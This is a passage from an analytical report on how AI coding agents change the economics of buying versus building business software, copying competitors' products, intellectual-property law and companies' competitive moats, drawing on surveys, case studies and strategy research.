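| Implementation is free | $52,000 | 49 seats |
| Upkeep costs half as much | $40,000 | 38 seats |
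| Implementation, verification and upkeep cost a tenth as much | $14,800 | 14 seats |

Free implementation makes building cheaper than buying for a company with 50 seats, but only by $2,000, or $56 a month for the whole company. Few managers would take responsibility for software to save so little. Cheaper upkeep matters much more, because upkeep makes up 62 per cent of the total cost in the example. Klotz cites a common rule of thumb that 60 to 80 per cent of a program's lifetime cost comes after the first version.

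Developers seem to use AI least for upkeep. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 per cent of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20 per cent used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. That may reflect caution more than any limit on what agents can do. If so, upkeep could become cheaper quite quickly once companies trust agents with it.

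The number of seats can matter more than all of this. A company with 200 seats pays the vendor $216,000 over three years, while building costs $58,000 if upkeep costs the same as it does for 50. Upkeep would probably cost more, because 200 people ask for more changes and a failure would do more harm. But even if upkeep alone rose fivefold, building would cost $202,000, which is still less than buying.

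*Some Learnings from Vibe Coding a Knowledge Hub in 13 Days*, by the venture capital firm Point Nine, similarly advises small companies to buy a product if a suitable one exists. Point Nine thinks the answer changes for a large company that pays millions of dollars for SaaS and has its own engineers.

### Which systems companies will go on buying

Klotz sorts business software into four types by how complex, company-specific and heavily regulated it is.

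| Type of software | Examples | Klotz's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple general tools | Internal dashboards, basic workflow automation | Build |
| Custom software that sets a company apart | Customer-facing features, a firm's own analytics | Consider building first |
| Standard software under heavy regulation | Financial reporting, healthcare records | Buy |
| Core systems of record | Company-wide planning systems, core banking | Buy, and build only add-ons |

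The advice to build simple general tools reverses the older prediction that companies would buy anything generic. Coase's reasoning can explain the change. If an agent can make a dashboard in an afternoon, choosing a vendor and negotiating a contract may take longer than building it.

Klotz's main argument against businesses building their own regulated systems is liability. The companies that sell coding agents disclaim responsibility for the code, so a business that builds its own payroll or reporting system bears the whole cost of a mistake, and its officers may be personally liable if the mistake breaks the law. An established vendor has already spent years collecting certificates and audit records. INSEAD Knowledge makes a similar point about passing risk to vendors, and notes that some vendors sell information that no agent can write. A law firm pays LexisNexis mainly for its legal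 database.

Klotz expects companies to keep a vendor's core system and build their own modules around it. A vendor could then keep nearly all its customers but lose add-on sales.

A company that builds its own software with agents still depends on suppliers, because it rents the agents. It pays by the token, and the agent's provider may see its source code and business rules. Klotz considers this weaker lock-in than a SaaS contract, since several providers offer comparable agents and the company owns the code whichever one it uses.

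Klotz derived these four types from theory and hasn't tested them on real decisions. Klotz also bases the argument on what agents could do in early 2026, and names complex business logic and links between large systems as their weak points. Better agents would make those systems easier to build, but they wouldn't change who is liable when a system fails.

### Two companies that built their own

A 70-person electronics maker in Hong Kong has gone much further than Klotz would advise. According to *When Code Is Free, What’s Left To Sell?*, by the research firm Forrester, the company's managing director is replacing all its SaaS products, including its planning, HR and customer systems. For the HR system, Forrester says, the HR manager spent two hours describing the job to Claude, which turned the interview into requirements and then into tasks for Codex. The company had a working system 48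 hours later.

The managing director says this saves tens of thousands of dollars a month in licences and transaction fees. That is at least about $280 per employee, far more than the $30 seat in the example, so the company can afford a lot of upkeep. He values the speed even more, because the new tools match the way his company works.

He also never reads the code, so it is hard to tell what maintaining it will cost the company. Forrester warns that the cost of maintaining code nobody understands builds up unnoticed. It thinks few organisations could copy him, because few have such a clear picture of how their own work gets done. Large organisations understand their own work less well than small ones, which limits the advantage they get from having more seats. Forrester also expects HR vendors such as Workday to keep customers who need software that satisfies auditors in 30 jurisdictions.

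Lucid Software, best known for its diagramming tools, has had a more mixed experience. For *Build vs. buy in the age of AI*, Berger Cabral (2026) interviewed Ben Nelson, a product manager there who wanted to brief salespeople before client meetings. Nelson looked at several commercial products and judged that they covered 50 to 60 per cent of what the team needed, mainly because they couldn't make full use of Lucid's data. He used AI to build a tool called Archie instead.

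Archie then took more money and work than expected. A trial with 30 people ran up hundreds of dollars a week in inference costs, because Archie uses a language model every time it runs. A bill of $300 a week would be about $43 a month per user. Lucid's data team had checked the original database queries, but these grew from 50 lines to nearly 5,000 as the AI added features. Nelson said nobody could have trusted the results if people hadn't stepped in.

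One person can make a prototype like this, but Berger Cabral estimates that a company-wide version needs a special team of at least eight people plus two engineering teams. Eight people would cost about $150,000 a month at the $224,000 a year that Tunguz gives for a senior engineer. Nelson still thinks Archie was worth building, because better sales meetings could bring in far more than Archie costs. But he called maintenance "the biggest unknown", and he would buy a product that met 80 per cent of the need.

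The interview appeared on the website of airfocus, a product that Lucid sells to product managers, so the publisher has a reason to emphasize the hidden costs of building software. It is still useful because it gives figures for costs that most success stories leave out.

### How many customers have done it?

The broadest evidence comes from a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, which the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026 and reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 32 per cent said their organisation had decided at least once to build a software product or feature with coding agents instead of buying it. The share was highest in technology companies, at 41 per cent, and lowest in the public and social sector, at 17 per cent.

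Regulation doesn't explain the pattern very well. Insurers were near the bottom at 19 per cent, as Klotz would predict, but healthcare providers and insurers were second at 39 per cent, and banks and other financial institutions were above average at 36 per cent. Some of these groups are small (only 47 people answered for healthcare). The survey also counts a bank that builds its own dashboard the same as one that builds its own accounting system.

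According to the online edition of McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), nearly half of the respondents whose companies profit most from AI reported such a decision, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. These companies may profit because they build their own tools, or they may have better engineers. Their respondents were also about three times as likely as the rest to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. In July, the accountancy firm EY (2026) surveyed senior leaders in the United States and found the same combination. Many of their organisations were developing custom software in-house, and most of the leaders were reconsidering their approach because of token costs.

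The 32 per cent is the share of organisations that have changed at least one decision. It doesn't show how much money vendors lost, whether the organisations would otherwise have bought the product, or whether anyone still uses the replacement.

Other surveys give different numbers because they sample different people. Retool's *Build vs. Buy Shift* (2026) found that 35 per cent of teams had already replaced at least one SaaS tool with something they built. But Retool sells a platform for building internal tools and surveyed 817 of its own customers and users, who are much more likely than other companies to build their own software. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* (2026) describes five startups that dropped SaaS contracts, too few to show how common this is.

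Most developers who build software in-house are not trying to replace a vendor. More than 30,000 people answered Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), and Malo and colleagues analysed the 13,338 who build software in-house. Of these, 77.3 per cent write small scripts and 63.0 per cent make internal tools for their team, but only 18.6 per cent said they were replacing paid vendors. A script that renames files or merges two spreadsheets usually replaces manual work, so no vendor loses a sale.

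Stack Overflow's 18.6 per cent can't be compared with McKinsey's 32 per cent to show a trend. McKinsey asked people about their whole organisation and counted purchases that never happened, while Stack Overflow asked developers about their own work. Malo and colleagues propose repeating the question by 2028. If agents keep improving and the share of builders who replace vendors hasn't risen, the strong version of the argument will look wrong.

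### Why the national accounts could miss a shift

Official statistics show no move towards building. According to Malo and colleagues, the software that American firms make for themselves fell from 14.0 per cent of private software investment in 2022 to 13.3 per cent in 2025. Packaged software, which firms buy ready-made, rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent.

These figures would look about the same even if companies had started to build much more of their own software. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has no market price for software that a company makes for its own use, so it values that software by what the company pays its developers. Suppose a firm pays ten developers $2 million a year, and agents let them build three times as many tools. The statistics still record $2 million. If the firm then cuts its team to eight, the recorded figure falls to $1.6 million, even though the firm is building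 more than before. The statistics would also leave out a tool that an accountant built with an agent, because the accountant isn't a developer.

The series also ends in 2025, the year most developers first got access to agents. Companies often sign software contracts for a year or more, so some hadn't yet had a chance to leave at renewal.

The rise in packaged software's share is harder to dismiss, because purchases have actual prices. If many firms had stopped buying, the share should have stopped growing. Forgone purchases may have slowed its growth, but through 2025 they were too small to reverse it.

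Customers can also stop paying for a product without building a replacement. A company that subscribes to a general AI assistant may use it to paraphrase text or summarise documents, and drop the specialised program it used before. Others may switch to free open-source alternatives, which have become more numerous since agents arrived.

### A lower price without a cancellation

A customer can benefit from being able to build its own software even if it never does. If the hard-to-price factors are small, the most it should pay per seat each month is the cost of building divided by the number of seats and then by the number of months.

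With 50 seats over 36 months, the limit is $58,000 ÷ 1,800 seat-months, or about $32 per seat per month. The vendor can charge $30 and ignore any threat to leave. With 200 seats, the limit is $58,000 ÷ 7,200, or about $8. That customer can refuse to pay more, and the vendor has good reason to give in. If serving a seat costs the vendor $3 a month, it earns $36,000 over three years at $8 and nothing if the customer leaves. At $30 it would have earned $194,400, so keeping the customer at the lower price cuts its profit from them by more than 80 per cent.

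In Citrini's story, the vendor gave a 30 per cent discount at renewal. The same discount would lower the price in the example from $30 to $21, and a customer would then need at least 77 seats for its own tool to cost less.

A customer's threat to build its own software works only if the vendor believes it. A salesperson may point out that the customer has left out the cost of upkeep, and a company with no engineers will struggle to convince anyone. Agents make the threat more believable because a customer can bring a working prototype to the meeting, even if finishing it would take months. The vendor then has to guess whether the customer would go through with it, and may prefer to offer a discount, especially if it can do so privately and keep charging everyone else full price.

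Vendors can also change what they charge for. PYMNTS reports that some have begun to meter AI agents' access to their products or to charge for results. A customer can compare its own costs more easily with a price per seat than with a fee for each customer complaint the software resolves.

Neither McKinsey's question nor Stack Overflow's would pick up a discount won in this way, because the customer went on buying.

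## How easily can rivals copy software built with AI?

A rival vendor has to match most of the original product, keep the copy running and persuade new customers to try it, while a customer that builds its own tool needs only the features it uses. Copying software was cheaper than inventing it long before AI, and agents have made part of the work much cheaper.

### What copying used to cost

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They compared what the inventing firm spent to develop and launch each product with what an imitator would have to spend on its own version, including research, prototypes, factory equipment and the first marketing. On average, the copy cost about 65 per cent as much as the original and took about 70 per cent as long. But for about one product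 in seven, the copy cost at least as much as the original, often because the inventor had know-how that its rivals lacked.

An imitator saves money mainly because the inventor has already found out what to make. In software, a copier can see from the outside which features the original has and which ones customers praise. The copier still has to build them, but agents are best at building to a known pattern.

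Suppose the hypothetical scheduling firm spent $3.5 million of its $10 million finding out what clients wanted, and a rival copying its software can skip that work. The table uses the rule from the cost estimates above, in which agents cut the cost of a share s of the building work to a tenth.

| Cost in $ millions | Before agents | s = 0.3 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | 10.0 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
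| Copier | 6.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Copier's cost as a share of the inventor's | 65% | 58% | 34% |

Agents save both firms the same amount, but the copier's costs were lower to begin with, so they fall by a larger share. A copier with 100 clients, each bringing in $8,000 a year after direct costs, would take about eight years to earn back $6.5 million without agents, and a little over two years to earn back $1.8 million with them. The 65 per cent figure comes from manufacturing, so it may not fit software well. But the direction of the change depends only on agents being better at building a known product than at working out what to build, and Epoch AI's tests of judgement suggest that they still are.

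### A week's work for $1,100

Cloudflare, which runs websites for other companies, used AI to copy Next.js, a popular open-source framework for building websites whose main developer, Vercel, is a competitor. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* (2026), Cloudflare's Steve Faulkner says one engineer built the replacement, called vinext, by directing an AI model through more than 800 sessions. The tokens cost about $1,100, on top of the engineer's pay. Vinext covered 94 per cent of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers.

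Faulkner explains that Next.js suited an agent because it has thorough public documentation and a huge set of public tests. Cloudflare carried over many of those tests, so the agent could check its work against the original's behaviour. Vite, an existing open-source tool, also provided much of the underlying functionality. Few companies publish the tests for their commercial products, and anyone copying the scheduling program would have to find out by trial and error how it handles a night shift when the clocks change.

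Even with those advantages, Faulkner had to reject changes that looked right but didn't match what Next.js does. The first version couldn't prepare pages in advance when a site was built, and Cloudflare called it experimental because it had never carried heavy traffic. Within days Vercel reported seven security holes in it, two of them critical. Tests written to show that a feature works often miss what an attacker will try.

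### Twelve applications in twelve days

The Craft suite is a much more ambitious attempt to copy products whose code and tests are private. In early October 2026 a developer announced free, open-source replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop and Premiere Pro. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer built them with Claude Opus 5.5 and projected that they would reach roughly full parity with Adobe within a month. By 7 October the project had added competitors to Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint, as well as to AutoCAD and the audio editor Pro Tools.

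Malo and colleagues collected the public record of all 12 applications. In 12 days the suite received 11,760 commits and grew to 2.6 million lines of code, with nearly 31,000 test functions. At least 61 per cent of the commits credit an AI tool. A file in each project instructs agents to work on their own and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords. Outsiders also contributed, with 876 opening pull requests and 2,075 reporting faults or asking for features. Some projects had imported earlier work, so the 12 days may slightly understate the time spent.

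The project also publishes its own estimates of how ready each application is for real work, and the median is 50 per cent. The table shows six of the 12 applications.

| Application | Product it copies | Lines of code | Own estimate of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | 443,000 | 45% |
| FilmCraft | Premiere Pro | 372,000 | 56% |
| VectorCraft | Illustrator | 371,000 | 62% |
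| LightCraft | Lightroom | 209,000 | 61% |
| WordCraft | Word | 155,000 | 60% |
| CADCraft | AutoCAD | 146,000 | 38% |

PhotoCraft has the most code in the suite but one of the lowest ratings, so the amount of code is a poor guide to how close a copy is. Its rating was higher when the developers counted how many of Photoshop's features they had implemented, but they later began to judge whether a professional could rely on those features (Popular AI, 2026, *ArtCraft review*).

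Popular AI tried the applications on real tasks and concluded that they could not yet replace Adobe's "for most professional users". VectorCraft coped with ordinary drawing jobs, and PhotoCraft with basic and moderate image editing. EffectCraft and DesignCraft offered many familiar commands but failed at central parts of a professional's work. *Software is over* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the project, reports that LightCraft couldn't import the raw files from the author's camera, a basic job for that kind of program. Downes still found it hard to disagree with the headline, and thought the copies might need a year instead of a month.

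According to Popular AI, PhotoCraft's greatest weakness for professionals was exchanging complicated files with Photoshop. ArtCraft's own page, *PhotoCraft*, advertises that 134 of 135 real files were identical, byte for byte, after being opened and saved. Both can be true, because a program can pass that test by writing back unchanged the parts of a file it doesn't understand, and problems start only when somebody edits those parts.

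The developer has since said the copies are not close to ready. According to InfoQ, the roadmap estimates that full parity will take 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agent work, which ten agents running day and night would finish in 10 to 17 days. That would be alarming for Adobe if the estimate were sound, but the project had recently expected to finish everything within a month. The estimate also assumes that the developers already know what is missing, when they learn much of that only after a user's file comes out wrong.

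### Do people use the copies?

The number of alternatives to paid software has grown. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion, Grammarly and Trello, before they began searching, so that they wouldn't pick only the famous cases. They found 575 open-source projects that seemed to do the same core job and had at least 20 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. That figure is an upper bound, because keyword rules made some of the matches. They found 45 when they counted only active projects with at least 50 stars that named the product they were meant to replace.

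About two-thirds of the 575 alternatives already existed when coding agents began to spread in February 2025. The 191 that appeared later are concentrated among alternatives to narrow products. They include all six alternatives to Screen Studio, a screen recorder, and four of the five alternatives to Smallpdf.

New projects also tend to have few contributors. In the smaller, stricter sample, alternatives from the agent period had a median of four, compared with 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because older projects have had years to recruit and the unsuccessful ones may have dropped out of the sample. Still, a company choosing a tool to use for five years has reason to worry about one that four people maintain.

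The best usage figures come from Homebrew, a program that developers use to install software on Macs. They count installations by people who share their data, so they don't measure paying customers. Bruno is a free alternative to Postman, a tool for testing how programs exchange data. Its installs went from almost nothing to 75,820 a year, or 54 per cent of Postman's. AppFlowy, a free alternative to the note-taking and planning program Notion, reached 2.4 per cent of Notion's installs. Even so, Postman's yearly installs more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, and Notion's rose about tenfold.

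Bruno shows that a free copy can win a large audience, but its developers started it before ChatGPT existed, so agents had little to do with it. It probably succeeded partly because it keeps developers' files on their own machines, while Postman had been pushing users towards online accounts. A developer can also switch to Bruno without their colleagues, whereas a team that shares its notes in Notion has to switch together.

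Demirer and colleagues counted the new apps released each month and measured how much people used them in their first three months. On Apple's App Store, the number rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the agents of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's Play Store recovered from 42,000 new apps a month to about 60,000 after a long decline. But total use of each month's new apps stayed flat on Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling on Chrome's.

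A larger share of the new apps also attracted almost no users. On the App Store, the proportion with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps don't even help a few people find something that suits them better. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the number of apps with some users may have grown even as their share shrank, with the same total use spread across more of them. If 21 per cent of 40,000 new apps a month find a modest audience, that is 8,400 apps, while 14 per cent of 100,000 is 14,000.

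The paper offers two explanations for the flat total but doesn't establish which is right. The new apps may be poor, because agents speed up the coding but people still have to test a product and adjust it until others want it. Or the apps may be good enough, but users have limited attention and learn about new software slowly, through search rankings and recommendations. Better agents would help with the first problem but worsen the second, because more newcomers would compete for the same places in the rankings. The total also stayed flat when the researchers used periods other than three months, which is slight evidence against slow discovery, although users have had little time to find apps released in 2026.

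None of this covers the software that companies buy, where a salesperson can offer a copy directly to the original's customers. The scheduling firm's rival doesn't need a high app store ranking if it can phone 100 clients.

### What the law lets a copier do

Copyright protects the code somebody wrote, but anyone may write different code that does the same thing. PhotoCraft advertises that it has Photoshop's menus and shortcuts. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), an American appeals court ruled that a spreadsheet's menu commands were a method of operation, which copyright doesn't cover. The Supreme Court split evenly on the case, which left the ruling in place but didn't make it binding nationwide.

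Companies that want to copy a program without infringing its copyright use a clean-room rewrite. One team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), Altai had to pay damages for a program that contained its rival's code, but not for a later version that new programmers wrote without that code. A clean-room rewrite used to take two teams months of work. Now one agent can write the description and another can write the program.

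The weak point is that the second agent may already have seen the original, because AI companies train their models on vast amounts of public code. This came up in March 2026 over chardet, a small program that works out how a text file is encoded. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used Claude to rewrite it and changed its licence. The old licence required anyone who distributed a modified version to share the changes, while the new one allows almost any use. Blanchard pointed out that the new code had under 2 per cent in common with the old. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard, having worked on the old code for years, had no right to change the licence.

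The Craft developers also call their work clean-room, though Malo and colleagues could not confirm this. Adobe's code is mostly private, so a model is much less likely to have trained on it. Cloudflare avoided the problem because Next.js's licence permits copying.

But the firm that makes the copy may not own it. The US Copyright Office's report on copyrightability (January 2025) concluded that copyright covers only what a person creates, and that writing prompts doesn't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. People can still claim copyright in the parts they wrote or substantially changed, and in a creative arrangement of the whole. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the only author of a picture, so the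 ruling doesn't settle how much a developer must contribute to a program that an agent mostly wrote.

Under these rules, a firm whose agents write its product can therefore rebuild a competitor's features at little legal risk, but if its own code gets out, it may struggle to stop others from using it word for word. Anthropic faced this problem in March 2026, when it accidentally published about half a million lines of the code behind Claude Code. It sent GitHub takedown notices, which rely on copyright, but the head of Claude Code had said a few months earlier that the tool had written everything he contributed to it in the previous 30 days. Developers also used agents to rewrite the leaked program in other languages, and the notices were less effective against those versions.

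Most SaaS vendors have a simpler protection because their code never leaves their servers. Trade secret law covers that code whether a person or an AI wrote it, as long as the firm takes reasonable care to keep it secret. But the law allows a rival to work out the secret independently or by examining a product it obtained honestly, unless a contract forbids it. Malo and colleagues describe how agents can help by clicking through a program and recording how it responds, studying a demonstration video, or inspecting the compiled files of a program installed on a computer. A vendor could hide its manuals or display a message telling agents to stay away, but nobody has shown that these measures work, and AI companies advise that agents should not treat text on a screen as an order.

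Patents are stronger because they cover what an invention does, so even a perfect clean-room copy can infringe one. They are also harder to get. A human must have conceived the invention, and since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) American courts have rejected many patents on familiar business practices run on a computer. Much of a scheduling program would fit that description. Even where patents are easier to get, they may only slow imitators down. Mansfield and colleagues found that patents typically raised the cost of copying by about 11 per cent, and that rivals copied around 60 per cent of successful patented products within four years.

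### The free code underneath

Vinext cost $1,100 partly because volunteers and small companies had already built Vite. Copies of most other products also depend on free code that someone else maintains. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* that agents could weaken that supply. "Vibe coding" means letting an agent write the program without studying the code.

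Many maintainers earn nothing directly from their code. They make a living from visitors to their websites, some of whom buy a paid version, offer a job or report a fault. When an agent picks a project, reads its instructions and installs it, the person who gave it the task may never learn the project's name. Suppose a project has 100,000 users, all of whom read its documentation. Agents double the number of users, but only 30 per cent of them now visit the site. Visitors fall to 60,000, so sales to visitors fall by 40 per cent.

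In Koren and colleagues' economic model, agents have two opposite effects on the supply of shared code. They make new projects cheaper to create, which encourages people to start and share them, but they also cut off the attention that rewards people for sharing. If attention is the only reward, the second effect is stronger. Fewer people share their code, its quality falls, and society ends up worse off even though each programmer is more productive. But companies that rely on a project can also pay its maintainers directly, and some large firms already employ them.

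Tailwind, a popular tool for styling websites, fits the model closely. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, said that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent, although more people were using Tailwind than ever. The company laid off three of its four engineers. Tailwind is only one company, and agents may have reduced its sales in two ways, by drawing visitors away from its documentation and by producing the kind of ready-made designs it sold.

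So far, programmers have kept publishing new free code. Malo and colleagues found that the number of new packages on PyPI, where programmers share Python code, grew by 1 per cent a year between ChatGPT's release and early 2025, and by 23 per cent a year after agents arrived. On the equivalent site for Rust, growth rose from 19 to 123 per cent a year. But the number of new packages can rise even as widely used older ones lose their maintainers. A rival that built its copy on one of those older packages would then have to fix faults and security holes itself, and pay for upkeep it used to get free.

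## Can AI that everyone can rent give a company a lasting advantage?

Once rivals can cheaply copy a product's features, the company that makes it needs another advantage to keep its customers. Many executives hope AI will be that advantage, because they expect to use it earlier or better than their competitors. Strategy researchers are mostly sceptical, since competitors can rent the same AI.

### Valuable but not rare

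The sceptics rely on a test from *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (Barney, 1991). A resource, which can be anything from a patent to a good reputation, gives a company a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to substitute. The last condition means that rivals can't get the same result another way.

A rented coding agent is valuable but not rare, because the scheduling firm's rival can open an account with the same provider today. If that provider refused, the rival could rent a similar agent from one of several others. A resource has to meet all four conditions to give a company a lasting advantage, so the agent can't provide one on its own.

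Companies still have to use agents, because a company that refused would have higher costs than its competitors. A combination can also be rare even when its parts are common. For example, a law firm can connect a rented model to its own 40 years of contracts, which other firms don't have. The serious disagreement is about how long such combinations stay hard for rivals to match.

### Electricity, railways and computers

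*IT Doesn't Matter* (Carr, 2003) made a similar argument about computers. Carr separated proprietary technologies, such as a patented drug, from infrastructural ones, such as railways and electricity, which are worth far more when everyone shares them. An infrastructural technology can give a company an advantage briefly, while few others have it. Before power grids spread, the largest American maker of nuts and bolts had its factory near Niagara Falls, close to an early hydroelectric plant. Once every factory had electricity, that location mattered much less.

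Carr's best software example is American Hospital Supply, which in 1976 began letting hospitals order goods electronically. No other distributor offered this for several years, and from 1978 to 1983 the company's profits grew by 18 per cent a year. Then personal computers and standard networks arrived, and the company's closed system became outdated. By the early 1990s, executives saw the system as "a millstone around their necks".

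According to MIT Technology Review, Carr said that only the shared machinery of information technology had lost its strategic value, and that information and the people using it still mattered. He was replying to the many readers who took him to mean that the technology was useless.

Carr expected companies to buy the same ready-made programs, because writing their own cost far more, and so to end up with the same ways of working. Agents have made custom programs cheaper, so companies' software could become less alike. But agents are as widely available as ready-made programs were, so a custom program gives a lasting advantage only if the idea behind it is hard to copy.

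Barney has since applied the 1991 test to AI, with David Wingate and Barclay Burns, in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In their example, startups that sell AI therapists all build on the same few models, so their products will perform about equally well. The winner will be the company with some other advantage, such as better relationships with the people who refer patients. The three writers call the differences that remain once everyone has AI "residual heterogeneity".

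They expect these differences to come mainly from human creativity, because they think AI only recombines what it has already seen. This part of the argument has become less convincing. One of their examples is that language models can't solve arbitrary arithmetic problems. If agents become as inventive as people, companies will be able to rent inventiveness too, which will strengthen the case that AI makes companies more alike.

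In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney gives the simpler example of two companies that each ask a chatbot for seven toothbrush innovations and get the same seven. That is roughly true if they ask the same question and supply the same information, but a company that also gives the model ten years of its customers' complaints will get a different list.

### The Google memo and what followed

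In April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, wrote an internal memo saying that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat. According to Fortune (2023), Sernau thought Google was losing its edge to open-source models, such as Meta's LLaMA, which had leaked to the public a month earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the memo in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad stressed that the memo was one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it.

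Sernau was right that a model's abilities don't stay exclusive for long. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap is wider on some other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills in October. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions, so open models may be somewhat weaker than their public scores suggest.

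The memo also predicted that open models would beat the big companies, and that hasn't happened. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. So a lead of a few months has been worth a great deal to companies that can keep renewing it by training new models.

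A company that rents its AI has no such lead to renew. If its provider raised prices or cut it off, the company could run a slightly older open equivalent itself. Its competitors could do the same, which makes the AI even less rare.

### Who profits when copying is easy

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn little from their inventions while imitators do well. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the British company EMI, whose engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. It lost the lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

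Teece argues that who profits from an invention depends partly on how well the inventor can protect it. Protection is tight for the formula for Coca-Cola's syrup and loose for a mathematical method that anyone can use. Protection for software is fairly loose, since rivals can lawfully write their own version of most programs. When protection is loose, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things needed to sell the invention, such as marketing, manufacturing and after-sales service. Royal Crown was the first company to sell diet cola and the first to sell cola in a can, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately and Royal Crown gained little from either idea.

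Some complementary assets protect profits better than others. The equipment for making running shoes is mostly general-purpose, so a newcomer can easily find a factory. Mazda's rotary engine needed specialised repair shops, which take time to build. For the scheduling firm, rented servers and coding agents are like the shoe equipment, while salespeople who understand hospital shifts are more like the repair shops.

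Teece argued that companies first compete over which design is best, and complementary assets become decisive only after customers have settled on one. An inventor is more likely to find the winning design if it works closely with customers and can make prototypes cheaply. Agents make prototypes very cheap, which should help inventors in new kinds of software. In payroll or accounting, where customers settled on the basic design long ago, companies that already have the customers should have the advantage under Teece's theory.

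*Good news* (Immerman and Rodriguez, 2026) argues that the value of today's software companies was never in their code. If it had been, it says, free open-source programs or cheap programmers abroad would have ruined these companies long ago. Immerman and Rodriguez work at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in software startups, including two that the article praises, Decagon and Hebbia, so the firm gains if investors believe the argument.

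The argument is sound but incomplete, because the expense of writing code also kept out companies that already had the other assets. An accountancy firm with thousands of small clients has their trust and their records, and it can now afford to build the bookkeeping software it used to recommend. Jacobides and Puntoni report that consultancies and the firms that install software have begun to sell their own AI products. So a software vendor can lose its profit to a company new to the software business.

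### Seven possible moats

Immerman and Rodriguez go through a list of moats from Hamilton Helmer's book *Seven Powers*. The table uses a similar list and adds regulatory approval and know-how in using agents. The last column is a judgement, because the evidence is mostly individual cases and reasoning.

| Moat | How it keeps rivals out | Likely effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Large firms spread fixed costs over more customers | Weaker for writing code, perhaps stronger for running AI |
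| Network effects | Each new user makes the product more useful to the others | Little change |
| Switching costs | Leaving costs the customer more than staying | Weaker |
| Brand | Buyers trust a name they know | Probably stronger |
| Proprietary data | Rivals can't get the same information | Stronger if the data is exclusive |
| Regulatory approval | Newcomers must wait for permission | Little change |
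| Know-how with agents | Rivals get less out of the same tools | New, but likely to spread |

#### Scale

The scheduling firm's $10 million product cost it $10,000 per client, while a rival with 100 clients would spend $100,000 per client to build the same thing. If agents cut the cost of building it to $1 million, those costs fall to $1,000 and $10,000, and the larger firm's cost advantage shrinks from $90,000 per client to $9,000.

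Scale may matter more for products that run on AI than for traditional software. Immerman and Rodriguez expect the biggest buyers of tokens to get them more cheaply, though they give no figures. Foundation Capital's typical fast-growing AI startup has a gross margin of 25 per cent, so it spends 75 cents of each dollar of revenue on delivering its product. A 10 per cent volume discount on all of that would save it 7.5 cents. The same discount would save a traditional SaaS firm with an 80 per cent margin only 2 cents.

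#### Network effects

An agent can copy Figma, a design tool that whole teams use together, but a user's colleagues would still be on the original. Having existing users may also protect Notion, whose installs kept growing despite a free alternative, although Malo and colleagues' figures don't show how much of that growth came from its network of users rather than its quality or marketing.

Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, benefits from a different kind of network. Other companies sell thousands of add-ons for its product, and many workers already know how to use it. Immerman and Rodriguez expect both to keep attracting customers. Agents could weaken this advantage, though, because a newcomer can use them to write the add-ons its own product lacks.

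#### Switching costs

Even Immerman and Rodriguez accept that agents weaken this moat, because agents can do much of the work of moving to a new vendor. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) explain part of why switching gets easier. Companies have often needed a separate connector for each pair of programs that exchange data. Ten programs can need 45 connectors, and replacing one can mean rebuilding nine. If all ten connect to one shared standard, they need only ten connectors, and replacing a program means rebuilding one. Klein and Wieczorek conclude that customers can change providers of small, disposable tools instantly.

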